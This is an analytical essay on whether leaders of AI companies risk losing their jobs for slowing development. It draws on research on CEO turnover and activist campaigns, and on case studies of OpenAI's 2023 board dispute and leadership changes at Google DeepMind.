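Severance pay and other real costs to shareholders account for only a small part of the $200 million. Taylor attributed most of it to entrenchment, meaning that directors keep a chief executive whom shareholders would be better off replacing. In the model, shareholder value would rise by 3% if directors stopped acting as if replacement were so expensive. The $200 million is an inference, though, and would also reflect any reasons for keeping weak chiefs that the model omits.

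Entrenchment would protect a chief executive who slows development as well as one who performs badly. How much protection it would give at an AI company depends on whether directors' reluctance to dismiss a chief executive grows with the size of the business. Reluctance equivalent to a $200 million cost would hardly matter if directors thought a delay was costing billions.

Boards also have reason to hesitate before dismissing a successful chief executive. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Jensen Huang Just Resigned From Nvidia*, cites a 2021 study of 187 forced exits at American companies. When a board forced out a chief executive whose company's shares had beaten the market, the share price fell by 3.4% around the news and trailed the market by a median of 13 percentage points over the next three years. The dismissal may not have caused all of this underperformance, since a board that ousts a successful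 leader may already know of other trouble.

### Failing together is only partly safer

According to the theory of reputational herding, observers are more forgiving of a mistake that everyone made. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, tested whether boards are this forgiving. They collected 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009 and classed 875 as forced. They estimated how much of each company's performance came from industry or market conditions, which a chief executive doesn't control, and how much was specific to the company. They then checked which part predicted dismissals. If boards ignored shared luck, only the company-specific part would predict them.

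Both parts affected the probability of a forced exit, which doubled when an industry's performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th. A bad year for the whole stock market had a smaller effect. The industry result held when Jenter and Kanaan let sensitivity to shared conditions vary by industry, and then by company.

If all the chief executives in an industry make the same mistake, the industry's returns fall and more of them than usual lose their jobs, including those who only copied the others. This conflicts with the herding theory that copying rivals protects an executive. But copying can still be the safer choice. Jenter and Kanaan found some evidence that boards partly discount shared losses, so a given loss is probably less dangerous to a chief executive when rivals suffer it too.

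If the leading AI companies slowed down together and their shares fell, all of their chief executives would probably be at somewhat greater risk of dismissal, because boards don't fully separate luck from skill. The same would be true if none of them slowed down and AI shares crashed. In a boom, however, a chief executive who slows down alone may benefit, because the board will give them some credit for the general rise in AI shares.

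Economists disagree about why boards act this way. Fisman and colleagues (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, suggested that shareholder pressure to act after losses leads directors to blame chiefs for things outside the chiefs' control. *CEO Turnover in a Competitive Assignment Framework* (2010) argues that such dismissals need not be mistakes, because a company may need a leader with different skills when conditions in its industry change, even if the present one did nothing wrong. Succession planning also seems to matter, since *Changing of the Guards* found that boards with succession plans rely mainly on information about their own company when they dismiss a chief.

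If Fisman and colleagues are right, shielding directors from shareholders would help a cautious chief executive keep the job. It would help much less if the directors themselves concluded that a fast-moving industry needed a faster leader.

Either way, the result supports the prediction that boards punish CEOs for falling behind, whatever their motive. Directors can check how an industry performed, but they must rely on the CEO's explanation for why a model is late. If they don't fully account for industry performance, a CEO can hardly count on them to excuse a delay caused by caution. The risk may also be higher where competition is intense. *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover* found that after large tariff cuts exposed industries to more competition, boards forced out more CEOs and responded more strongly to poor performance.

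### Fund managers and analysts who stood apart

A chief executive makes only a few large decisions, and outsiders struggle to tell which were unusual. Fund managers and stock analysts make many decisions that are easy to compare with those of their peers, so studying them is a better way to test whether people are penalized for being different.

Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, used data from 1992 to 1994 and found that a young manager's job depended more on performance than an older manager's did. The pattern of dismissals gave young managers a reason to avoid unsystematic risk, the risk that comes from a fund's particular choices and not from the market as a whole. They also had a reason to crowd into popular sectors, because the make-up of their portfolios seemed to affect their job prospects directly. Young managers did take less unsystematic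 risk and hold more conventional portfolios than older managers. This is good evidence for the prediction that people exposed to dismissal conform, although young managers might also choose conventional portfolios because they have less confidence in their own judgment.

In an earlier draft, Chevalier and Ellison suggested that fund companies sometimes fire a manager partly to attract new money. *Performance Isn't Everything* (Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche, 2020) later confirmed that a fund's returns and the flow of money into it are among the main influences on its manager's career. An AI company that needed to raise money might likewise replace its chief executive to please investors, even if the directors still thought the executive was capable.

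The most direct evidence on differing from peers comes from analysts who forecast companies' earnings. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus. So an inexperienced analyst seems to be penalized for differing from others, in addition to any penalty for being wrong. Experienced analysts had some protection, as the models predict for people with established reputations.

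A leader who slows development during a boom departs from the consensus on the cautious side, while a bold forecast can fall on either side. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that, among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus tended to have better careers, such as a move to a more prestigious firm. During the stock market boom of the late 1990s, accuracy mattered less to analysts' careers than before, and optimism mattered more.

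This finding suggests that people may not be rewarded for good sense during an AI boom. But brokerage firms had a special reason to favor optimistic analysts, because optimism helped the firms sell shares. They favored optimism more strongly in analysts who covered companies whose shares the firm had helped to issue. An AI company has a similar interest in a chief executive who is optimistic about scaling, at least while it is raising money. However, its directors also have to deal with the consequences of any accident that follows, whereas a brokerage could leave most of the losses to its customers.

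### Founders whom venture investors replaced

A founder who depends on venture capital may be more at risk of being replaced than the chief executive of a large listed company. Venture investors make their money from a few very large successes. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) cites a sample of over 22,000 start-ups in which 75% became worthless and only 0.39% were worth $500 million or more when investors cashed out. Investors facing those odds have little reason to be patient with a founder who gives up growth.

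Start-ups that replace their founders tend to do worse than others, but that may only be because investors step in when a company is already in trouble. To isolate the effect of replacement, Ewens and Marx studied 14 American states that changed their laws on non-compete agreements, which prevent employees from leaving to work for a rival. These changes affected how many outside executives a start-up could hire, but did not depend on how well it was doing. When Ewens and Marx used only the replacements that these changes explained, replacing the founder appeared to improve performance.

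*Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) found that start-ups were more likely to replace their CEOs when prominent investors joined, though it also quotes the opposite view, that great venture capitalists never want to replace a founder.

Founders can also lose the CEO post when their companies do well. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, studied 4,172 Danish start-ups and found that founders were most likely to be replaced at the worst- and best-performing companies. They attribute this to a mismatch between the quality of the business and the ability of its founder, and argue that weak founders tend to be replaced by more able managers and strong founders by less able ones. Companies that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail afterwards, but those that survived grew considerably faster.

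These findings apply only loosely to the largest AI companies. Ewens and Marx's method measures the effect of replacement in cases where replacement depends on the supply of outside executives, and very few outsiders have run a frontier AI company. Most founders also give up much of their bargaining power as they raise money, but Anthropic's founders kept half of the general vote while the company raised $141 billion, which hardly any founder in these samples could have done.

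### How far an activist campaign raises the risk

Activist hedge funds' campaigns between 2001 and 2006 led to higher CEO turnover, according to *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (2007). But activists may have targeted companies whose CEOs were likely to leave anyway.

The best estimate of how an activist campaign itself affects whether a chief executive keeps the job comes from *Shareholder activism*, in which Fidrmuc, Gorrín and Zhao studied 3,799 campaigns at American companies from 2006 to 2018. When customers withdraw a lot of money from a mutual fund, its managers have to sell shares regardless of how good the companies are. Activists can then buy a stake more cheaply, which makes a campaign more likely for reasons unrelated to the chief executive. Using these forced sales, Fidrmuc and colleagues estimated that a campaign made a chief executive 22.7 percentage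 points less likely to be in the same job two years later. They found no statistically significant effect after one year or three years.

They concluded that activists speed up departures without adding to them in the long run, because other companies replace similar chief executives by the third year. The evidence for this is weaker than for the two-year effect, since their three-year estimate still showed more departures but was too imprecise to rule out no effect. In the unadjusted figures, 49% of targeted chief executives still had their jobs after three years, compared with 65% of the others.

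Hostile activist campaigns did broad and lasting harm to chief executives' careers, while other campaigns mainly brought departures forward. About 31% of campaigns were hostile, meaning that the activist threatened or began a lawsuit, a takeover or a vote to replace directors, or demanded new management. Activists were less likely to target chief executives whom the researchers expected to resist, such as those with a long tenure who also chaired the board, but those traits gave little protection once a campaign turned hostile. Many of the chief executives who left went on to run private companies, and Fidrmuc and colleagues describe the main effect as moving executives to other jobs rather than punishing them.

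Few activist investors openly ask for a new CEO. O'Kelley and Combe cite Barclays research showing that only 3% of campaigns in the first half of 2026 demanded management change. But Russell Reynolds Associates cites Barclays' count of 32 CEOs who resigned within a year of a campaign in 2025, the most on record. Some would have left anyway, since roughly one in nine CEOs at large American companies leaves each year.

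### Applying the results to AI companies

An executive's risk of being dismissed for slowing development depends partly on how much slowing lowers the company's results and partly on how much lower results raise the risk of dismissal. These studies measure only the second. On the older estimates, even a fall from the best tenth of companies to the worst adds at most six percentage points a year to the risk of a forced exit, or about 17% over three years. Jenter and Lewellen's work implies that the real increase is higher, because the older estimates miss chief executives who leave quietly under pressure. But a delay does not always lower the share price, as Anthropic's 15.9% rise showed.

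A board might also dismiss a chief executive for slowing development before any results arrive, because the directors want to go faster. Studies that relate dismissals to past returns would miss this, or would count it as a dismissal without a financial cause. At a company whose directors have firm views about AI, this is probably a greater risk to the executive than dismissal for poor returns, but no one knows how large it is.

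The studies' averages are also weak evidence about a founder with half the votes, because the samples of listed companies include many hired managers whom an ordinary board can replace. A board may also struggle to find a successor to a founder. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the AI chip maker Nvidia, resigned in November 2026 without a permanent successor, and Nvidia reinstated him within two weeks, according to Scripps News' *Jensen Huang was reinstated at Nvidia. What happened to other ousted CEOs?* (2026). The matter concerned his personal conduct, not the pace of development, but a board that wanted to remove a cautious founder would face the same problem.

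There are also too few AI companies to give a useful dismissal rate. If five chief executives slowed development for three years, and this added nothing to an ordinary 4.5% yearly risk of dismissal, the chance that all five would keep their jobs would be about 50%. If slowing doubled the risk to 9% a year, the chance would still be 24%. Three years without a dismissal would therefore be only weak evidence that slowing does not raise the risk of dismissal.

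## OpenAI in November 2023: the directors who lost their seats

Because there are so few AI companies to count, individual cases matter more. The best documented is OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. A law firm interviewed dozens of people about it, and several of the main participants later testified under oath. The dispute was probably not about caution versus speed, though many people remember it that way and are roughly right that the cautious side lost.

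### A board that answered to no investor

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial arm to raise money, and the nonprofit's board governed both. Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion but had no vote on who ran the company (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, had no shares. This was deliberate, and he often pointed out that the board could fire him.

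The board had six members, and four votes were enough to remove the chief executive. Three members worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

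The board could have used this power for or against a cautious chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Directors who thought speed endangered the mission could have dismissed a chief executive for going too fast, or kept one who gave up revenue to go slower. McCauley told the same court that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on executives keeping the board informed.

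Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which became the case after several board members left in quick succession. At the independent directors' request, he then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it by disappearing email, and only to the three independent directors, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

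### The five days

On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman was leaving. It said that he had not been "consistently candid" with directors, which hindered their work, and that it no longer had confidence in him. The announcement (OpenAI, 2023) gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chair but expected him to stay as an executive. He resigned the same day, and three more people soon followed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning.

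Over the weekend, the directors briefly discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever testified that he didn't know which side had approached the other first. He joined a call with Dario Amodei and others from Anthropic, and recalled that they were excited but raised practical obstacles that soon ended the talks. Sutskever opposed the merger, but recalled that the other directors were much more favourable, Toner most of all.

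OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that allowing this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) summarises a later interview in which she defended the same view. Toner also said that a company lawyer had told her she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once. She called this an intimidation tactic.

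By Sunday, Microsoft, the venture firm Thrive Capital, the investment firm Tiger Global and other investors were working to bring Altman back. They also wanted to replace the board and were considering new directors, including Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Altman told investors he would want a new board and governance structure if he returned. The directors refused. In a memo to staff that night, they called the dismissal the only way to defend OpenAI's mission, according to Malay Mail's *OpenAI stands by decision to fire Sam Altman despite pressure* (2023). They also appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati.

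Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. He testified in 2026 that he had changed sides to try to save the company (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026).

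The employees also had money at stake. Thrive had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. At that price, a 0.01% interest in the company was worth about $8.6 million on paper. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. No one can tell from the letter how many employees signed out of loyalty to Altman, how many out of anger at the board and how many to protect their money.

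The board gave in late on Tuesday, November 21. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, but not their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, three of the four directors who had removed Altman, lost their seats within five days of removing him. D'Angelo, the fourth, stayed. Taylor became chair, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers took the remaining seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors whose experience was mostly in running large organisations.

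### Whether the board wanted to slow down

The idea that the board acted to slow OpenAI's work spread quickly. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophes caused by AI. He wrote that misapplying effective altruism could have delayed AI's benefits to the world. News reports that weekend, citing unnamed sources, described a dispute between Sutskever and Altman over how fast OpenAI was commercialising potentially dangerous technology.

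In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for holding back the release of its chatbot, Claude. Altman objected to the paper's criticism of OpenAI, and Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported removing Toner from the board. Weeks after the paper appeared, Toner favoured merging OpenAI with Anthropic, so she may well have thought OpenAI was moving too fast. But she could have held that opinion and still voted to dismiss Altman for another reason.

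The directors consistently gave another reason for dismissing Altman. After leaving the board, Toner wrote that they had not been "motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" and that the decision concerned their ability to supervise the company. In testimony played at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, she said no single event had caused the dismissal and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

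An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale reached the same conclusion. Taylor and Summers, the two new directors, chose the firm and oversaw the review, according to an update from OpenAI (2023). The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board's original statement had accurately described its reasons. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

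The review is imperfect evidence because the two directors who commissioned it had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI never published the full report. OpenAI may also have welcomed the finding that safety was not the issue, since it would reassure customers. But Toner had no reason to help Altman, and her account of the motive matches WilmerHale's. The review also included findings unflattering to Altman. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Since people on opposite sides of the dispute agree about its cause, their account is probably right.

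Sworn testimony from 2025 and 2026 added detail but did not change this account. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury, whose role was advisory, sided with OpenAI and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's shift towards making money, so the verdict did not decide whether the directors had been right about Altman.

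One part of the testimony does connect candour with safety. Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever's memo included a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, he admitted that he had relied on Murati's account and had never asked the lawyer concerned. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it.

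If Murati's account is accurate, the complaint was still mainly about honesty. A board that can't trust what it is told about safety reviews can't judge whether the company should slow down, so it might remove a chief executive for dishonesty without having decided how fast the company should move. The same directors might also have dismissed a chief executive who lied to them to justify a delay. WilmerHale's statement that product safety was not a concern may therefore be slightly too strong, but its finding about the pace of development fits all the testimony so far.

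Even if Khosla was right, OpenAI would be a case of a board dismissing a leader for going too fast, rather than for caution, and then having to take him back.

### Emmett Shear's three days in charge

For about three days, OpenAI's chief executive was Emmett Shear, who had publicly favoured slower AI development. In September 2023, he had written on X that if the field was moving at a speed of 10, it should aim for 1 or 2, which he preferred to a complete pause. Many people saw his appointment as proof that the board wanted to slow down, and his departure could suggest that investors would not allow it.

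Shear's statements fit neither reading. When he took the job, he wrote that he had checked why the board removed Altman and that the reason was not a specific disagreement about safety. He added that he would not have accepted without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. He promised to hire an independent investigator to report on the dismissal within 30 days, and to talk to employees, investors and customers. He did not announce a delay to any model or a cut in research.

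Shear's tenure ended because the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Investors had been demanding Altman's return since before Shear took over, so his views can't have prompted their campaign. Employees wrote their letter after his appointment, and his views may have made some of them more willing to sign, but their stated complaint was how the directors had behaved. According to press reports, Shear told people he would leave if the board could not document its reasons for dismissing Altman, and he welcomed the final agreement as the safest way out.

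Shear therefore doesn't count as a chief executive who lost the job for slowing development. He didn't slow it, and the people who opposed him would probably have opposed any other replacement. His three days in the job suggest that a cautious successor needs the staff's consent even more than an established chief executive does. If Shear had tried to cut OpenAI's pace from 10 to 2, he would have needed researchers to carry out the plan, and nearly all of them had threatened to leave.

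### Why the board could not use its power

Nobody overruled the directors, and they kept their legal power throughout, but other people could make that power too damaging to use. Altman confirmed in court that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. In an earlier podcast interview, he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure.

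Employees had the most direct means of putting pressure on the board. An AI company's value depends heavily on a few hundred people who know how to build its models, and a board can't legally stop them from leaving. Mass resignations are ordinarily hard to organise because the first people to leave risk their income and can't be sure that others will follow. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. Anyone who signed the letter had a job waiting with the same colleagues and leader, which made the threat to leave credible.

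Microsoft, already an investor in OpenAI, could make the offer because it also supplied the computing power OpenAI needed to train and run its models, and had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. If it had hired the staff as well, it could have rebuilt much of the company elsewhere without a vote at OpenAI.

OpenAI also needed money it did not yet have. Microsoft had not handed over all of the $13 billion it had committed, and Mollman wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI could survive without Microsoft's support. Thrive could call off the share purchase. The directors held no equity, which was meant to make them independent of investors, but the company and its employees still depended on investors.

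Together, these pressures defeated the argument that Toner reportedly made to the executives. In principle, directors with a duty to humanity can let their company collapse if its work has become dangerous, and threatening to do so would give them great bargaining power. But OpenAI's collapse would not have stopped the work, because most of the researchers would have continued it at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. The move might have delayed them by some months, but after that the mission would probably have had less protection than before. By giving in, the directors at least kept D'Angelo on the board and got an investigation.

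The directors were partly responsible for their own defeat. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They expected the dismissal to ease the company's internal problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Because the directors refused to give examples, employees heard a vague accusation from people they hardly knew, about a leader whose success had made many of them rich.

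The board might have won if it had secured Murati's support beyond the first weekend, told Microsoft beforehand and published some of the evidence. Murati and Sutskever had supplied much of the case against Altman, but both later signed the letter for his return, which suggests that the directors lost allies they could have kept. However, better preparation would not have changed who owned the computers or what the employees' shares were worth. The case is strong evidence that legal control can fail when staff, supplier and funders unite against it, but weaker evidence that it always fails in that situation.

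Huamani and Madhani (2026) report in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that Nvidia's board also reversed itself in November 2026, unanimously reinstating Huang as chief executive days after rejecting his offer to return. They add that President Trump, who had called for the reinstatement, took credit for it. Nvidia's chair kept his position, unlike most of OpenAI's directors.

### What the case can and cannot test

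OpenAI in 2023 is a test of whether directors with no financial stake can remove a successful chief executive against the wishes of staff and investors. Altman's removal lasted five days. The case is not a test of whether a board will dismiss a chief executive who slows development, because Altman had not slowed it and the directors did not remove him over pace. But the public saw those directors as the cautious side, so other boards may have concluded that caution can lose directors their seats, even though it was not the reason for the dismissal.

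The investors and employees who helped Altman return might not support a chief executive who chose to slow down. Microsoft and Thrive wanted him back partly because he was making OpenAI more valuable, and employees were about to sell shares at a price that reflected his success. A chief executive whose delay had just halved that price could expect less help from investors and employees. Researchers might still support such an executive if they shared the worry about safety, and the events of 2023 suggest that nearly unanimous staff support matters more than a majority of the board. If the staff were divided, a supplier such as Microsoft would find it harder to hire the whole company away, and the directors' votes would matter more.

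The change of directors also changed who would judge the next dispute about pace. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Directors with less of that experience may be less likely to demand a slowdown themselves, but they might still accept one from a chief executive they trusted. After November 2023, the board publicly and unanimously declared its confidence in Altman.

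## Google and Apple: changes of leadership after falling behind

The complaints at Google and Apple had more to do with pace than the dispute at OpenAI, which was about trust. Both companies were late with AI products, outsiders called for both chief executives to go, and both later changed who ran their AI work. Neither company said it had delayed products for the sake of safety, so their experience mainly shows what can happen to leaders who fall behind.

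### Google's caution before ChatGPT

Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but let outsiders use it only in small, restricted trials. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of the engineers behind LaMDA, left in 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.AI, after failing to persuade Google to release theirs. In December 2022, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, and Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, defended the company's caution to staff. They said Google risked more than a start-up did if its chatbot gave wrong answers, because people rely on Google to be right.

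Google kept training larger models while it held back a product, so this was not very close to deliberate slowing, though it is the closest Google has come. Google had several reasons to delay the product. False or offensive answers could hurt users and Google's reputation, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have reduced advertising income from search. Pichai and Dean did not argue that the models were becoming too dangerous to build.

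Google lost two valuable engineers over its caution before that caution threatened any executive's job. After ChatGPT appeared, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2023, Pichai merged Google's two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the merger would bring both faster progress and safer systems.

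The calls for Pichai to go in February 2024 had more to do with a botched product than with slowness. The image generator in Gemini, Google's family of AI models, had produced absurd historical pictures, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and Google stopped it from drawing people. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that Google had to remove those who had let employees' politics override good products, up to and including Pichai. Mark Shmulik, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, asked whether Google had the right managers for its next era.

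Pichai kept his job. Neither critic could vote him out, because Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a majority of the votes. But he did not defend a slower pace, and in April 2024 he reorganised the company again to help it work "better and faster", as he put it in Google's *Building for our AI future*. Competition had pushed Google to abandon most of its caution about releasing chatbots in these years, without any dismissals at the top.

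### The change at DeepMind on August 5, 2026

For a while, Google's hurry seemed to have worked. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, outperformed its rivals and led OpenAI to declare its own code red. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (February 2026) gave Hassabis the credit.

The lead lasted only a few months. Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models, and Google's next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed its June launch date. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters reconstruction based on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development, gives the most detailed account of what followed. By August, Google had postponed the model by two months because internal tests showed that it still trailed its rivals in coding and other areas, not because it was too dangerous.

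Google was also losing senior researchers. Shazeer, whom it had brought back in 2024 through a deal with Character.AI reportedly worth $2.7 billion, left for OpenAI in June 2026. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis, joined Anthropic the same month, according to Cyprus Mail (2026).

On August 5, Pichai announced that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He became a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, which left DeepMind without a chief executive. On the same day, Dean and three colleagues left to start a company. Alphabet's shares fell by around 5%, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), or 4%, according to Cai.

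The fall in the share price suggests that shareholders valued Hassabis, or at least that they had not been hoping for this change. If they had blamed him for Google's slowness and wanted him out, the shares should have risen. This evidence is weak because investors learned the same day that Dean was leaving, and they may have taken both moves as a sign that Gemini was in worse trouble than they had thought.

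### Why Hassabis gave up the post

Google presented the change as something Hassabis wanted. In a note to staff, he wrote that AGI was close and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture", according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). He also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's AI drug discovery company, which he still runs. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed such a role.

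Good independent evidence supports this account. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that the move had been at least a year in the making and that nobody had pushed him out (Albergotti, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, 2026). Two of Cai's sources said that Hassabis had begun handing the management of Gemini to deputies soon after starting the project in 2023. In June 2025, Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to him (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025). Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its launch date a year after that appointment, so the delay can't have started the transfer of power.

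However, Google and people close to Hassabis have an incentive to say that he left willingly. A gradual demotion could also look like a slow transfer of duties. Four of Cai's sources said that some DeepMind leaders lost influence after the 2025 appointment, as Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in Gemini's development.

The delays may still explain why the change came in August. Google did not attribute the change to the delays, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), but Pichai wrote to staff that "we have to accelerate all this work". Most of DeepMind's staff learned of the change only as it became public. At the time, the flagship model was late and both of Gemini's remaining technical leaders were leaving. Google would probably have chosen a calmer time if it had been free to.

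Brin's influence is harder to measure. He had no executive title, but he had a co-founder's authority and a large share of the votes. Cai reports that he told hundreds of employees at an April meeting that DeepMind had to move faster, and that he urged key staff to commit fully to Gemini. He also pushed for more resources for recursive self-improvement. One source said Brin backed Kavukcuoglu. This is good evidence that Brin, who had power over Hassabis's job, was unhappy with DeepMind's speed, but Cai does not report that he asked for Hassabis to be removed.

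There was also a disagreement about what DeepMind should work on, which is easy to confuse with a disagreement about pace. Hassabis had pursued a wider range of research than rival laboratories. bdnews24 (2025), carrying an earlier Reuters investigation, reported that he had worked against some projects that might have brought Alphabet revenue or improved its position in the AI race, and had turned down an offer from OpenAI around 2019. Google defended his record and said that DeepMind's research was important to its commercial success. Senior managers in Google's cloud business, who compete with DeepMind for a limited supply of AI chips, expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease the tension. A laboratory that uses its chips for biology will probably build weaker chatbots, but its chief may have made that choice because he cares more about biology, not because he wants to slow frontier development.

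新智元's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), a Chinese report on the shake-up, repeats a rumour from the news site Pathfounders that Hassabis had planned to leave Google altogether at the same time as Dean. Managers supposedly feared that the share price would collapse and persuaded him to stay as chair for a while. If this were true, Google would have been trying to keep Hassabis rather than remove him. The claim deserves little weight, however, because Pathfounders relied on unnamed industry sources and Google said that the two men's moves were not connected.

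The most likely explanation is that Hassabis had wanted to give up daily management for some time, and that Google's leaders agreed more readily, and perhaps sooner, because Gemini was behind. Jenter and Lewellen ask whether a chief executive's departure would have happened if results had been good. In this case, if Gemini 3.5 Pro had been on time and ahead of its rivals, Hassabis would probably have moved to a similar role eventually, but perhaps not in August 2026. That makes poor results a partial cause of the change, and a smaller one than the headlines implied.

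Even the result is open to interpretation. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, wrote that Hassabis had been "elevated". He gained a post at the parent company but lost control of the models. This outcome fits the theory that a strong reputation protects a leader fairly well. Hassabis is a Nobel laureate who had run his laboratory for 16 years, and Google gave him a title and a wide remit when it might have dismissed a less eminent manager.

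### What Hassabis had said about slowing down

Hassabis had publicly favoured a slower pace for at least six months before the change. In January 2026, while discussing the shortage of memory chips and other limits on AI's growth, he said that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast" (Albergotti 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, he said that a slightly slower pace than he expected would be good but would take some coordination (Infinity Compliance, *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*). By June he was warning of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories (Stanford Graduate School of Business 2026).

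Hassabis published his most detailed proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14, three weeks before he gave up the post. He wrote that people could solve the technical risks of AI only if they gave themselves enough time, which they were not doing. He called on the United States to set up a standards body, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most capable models. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

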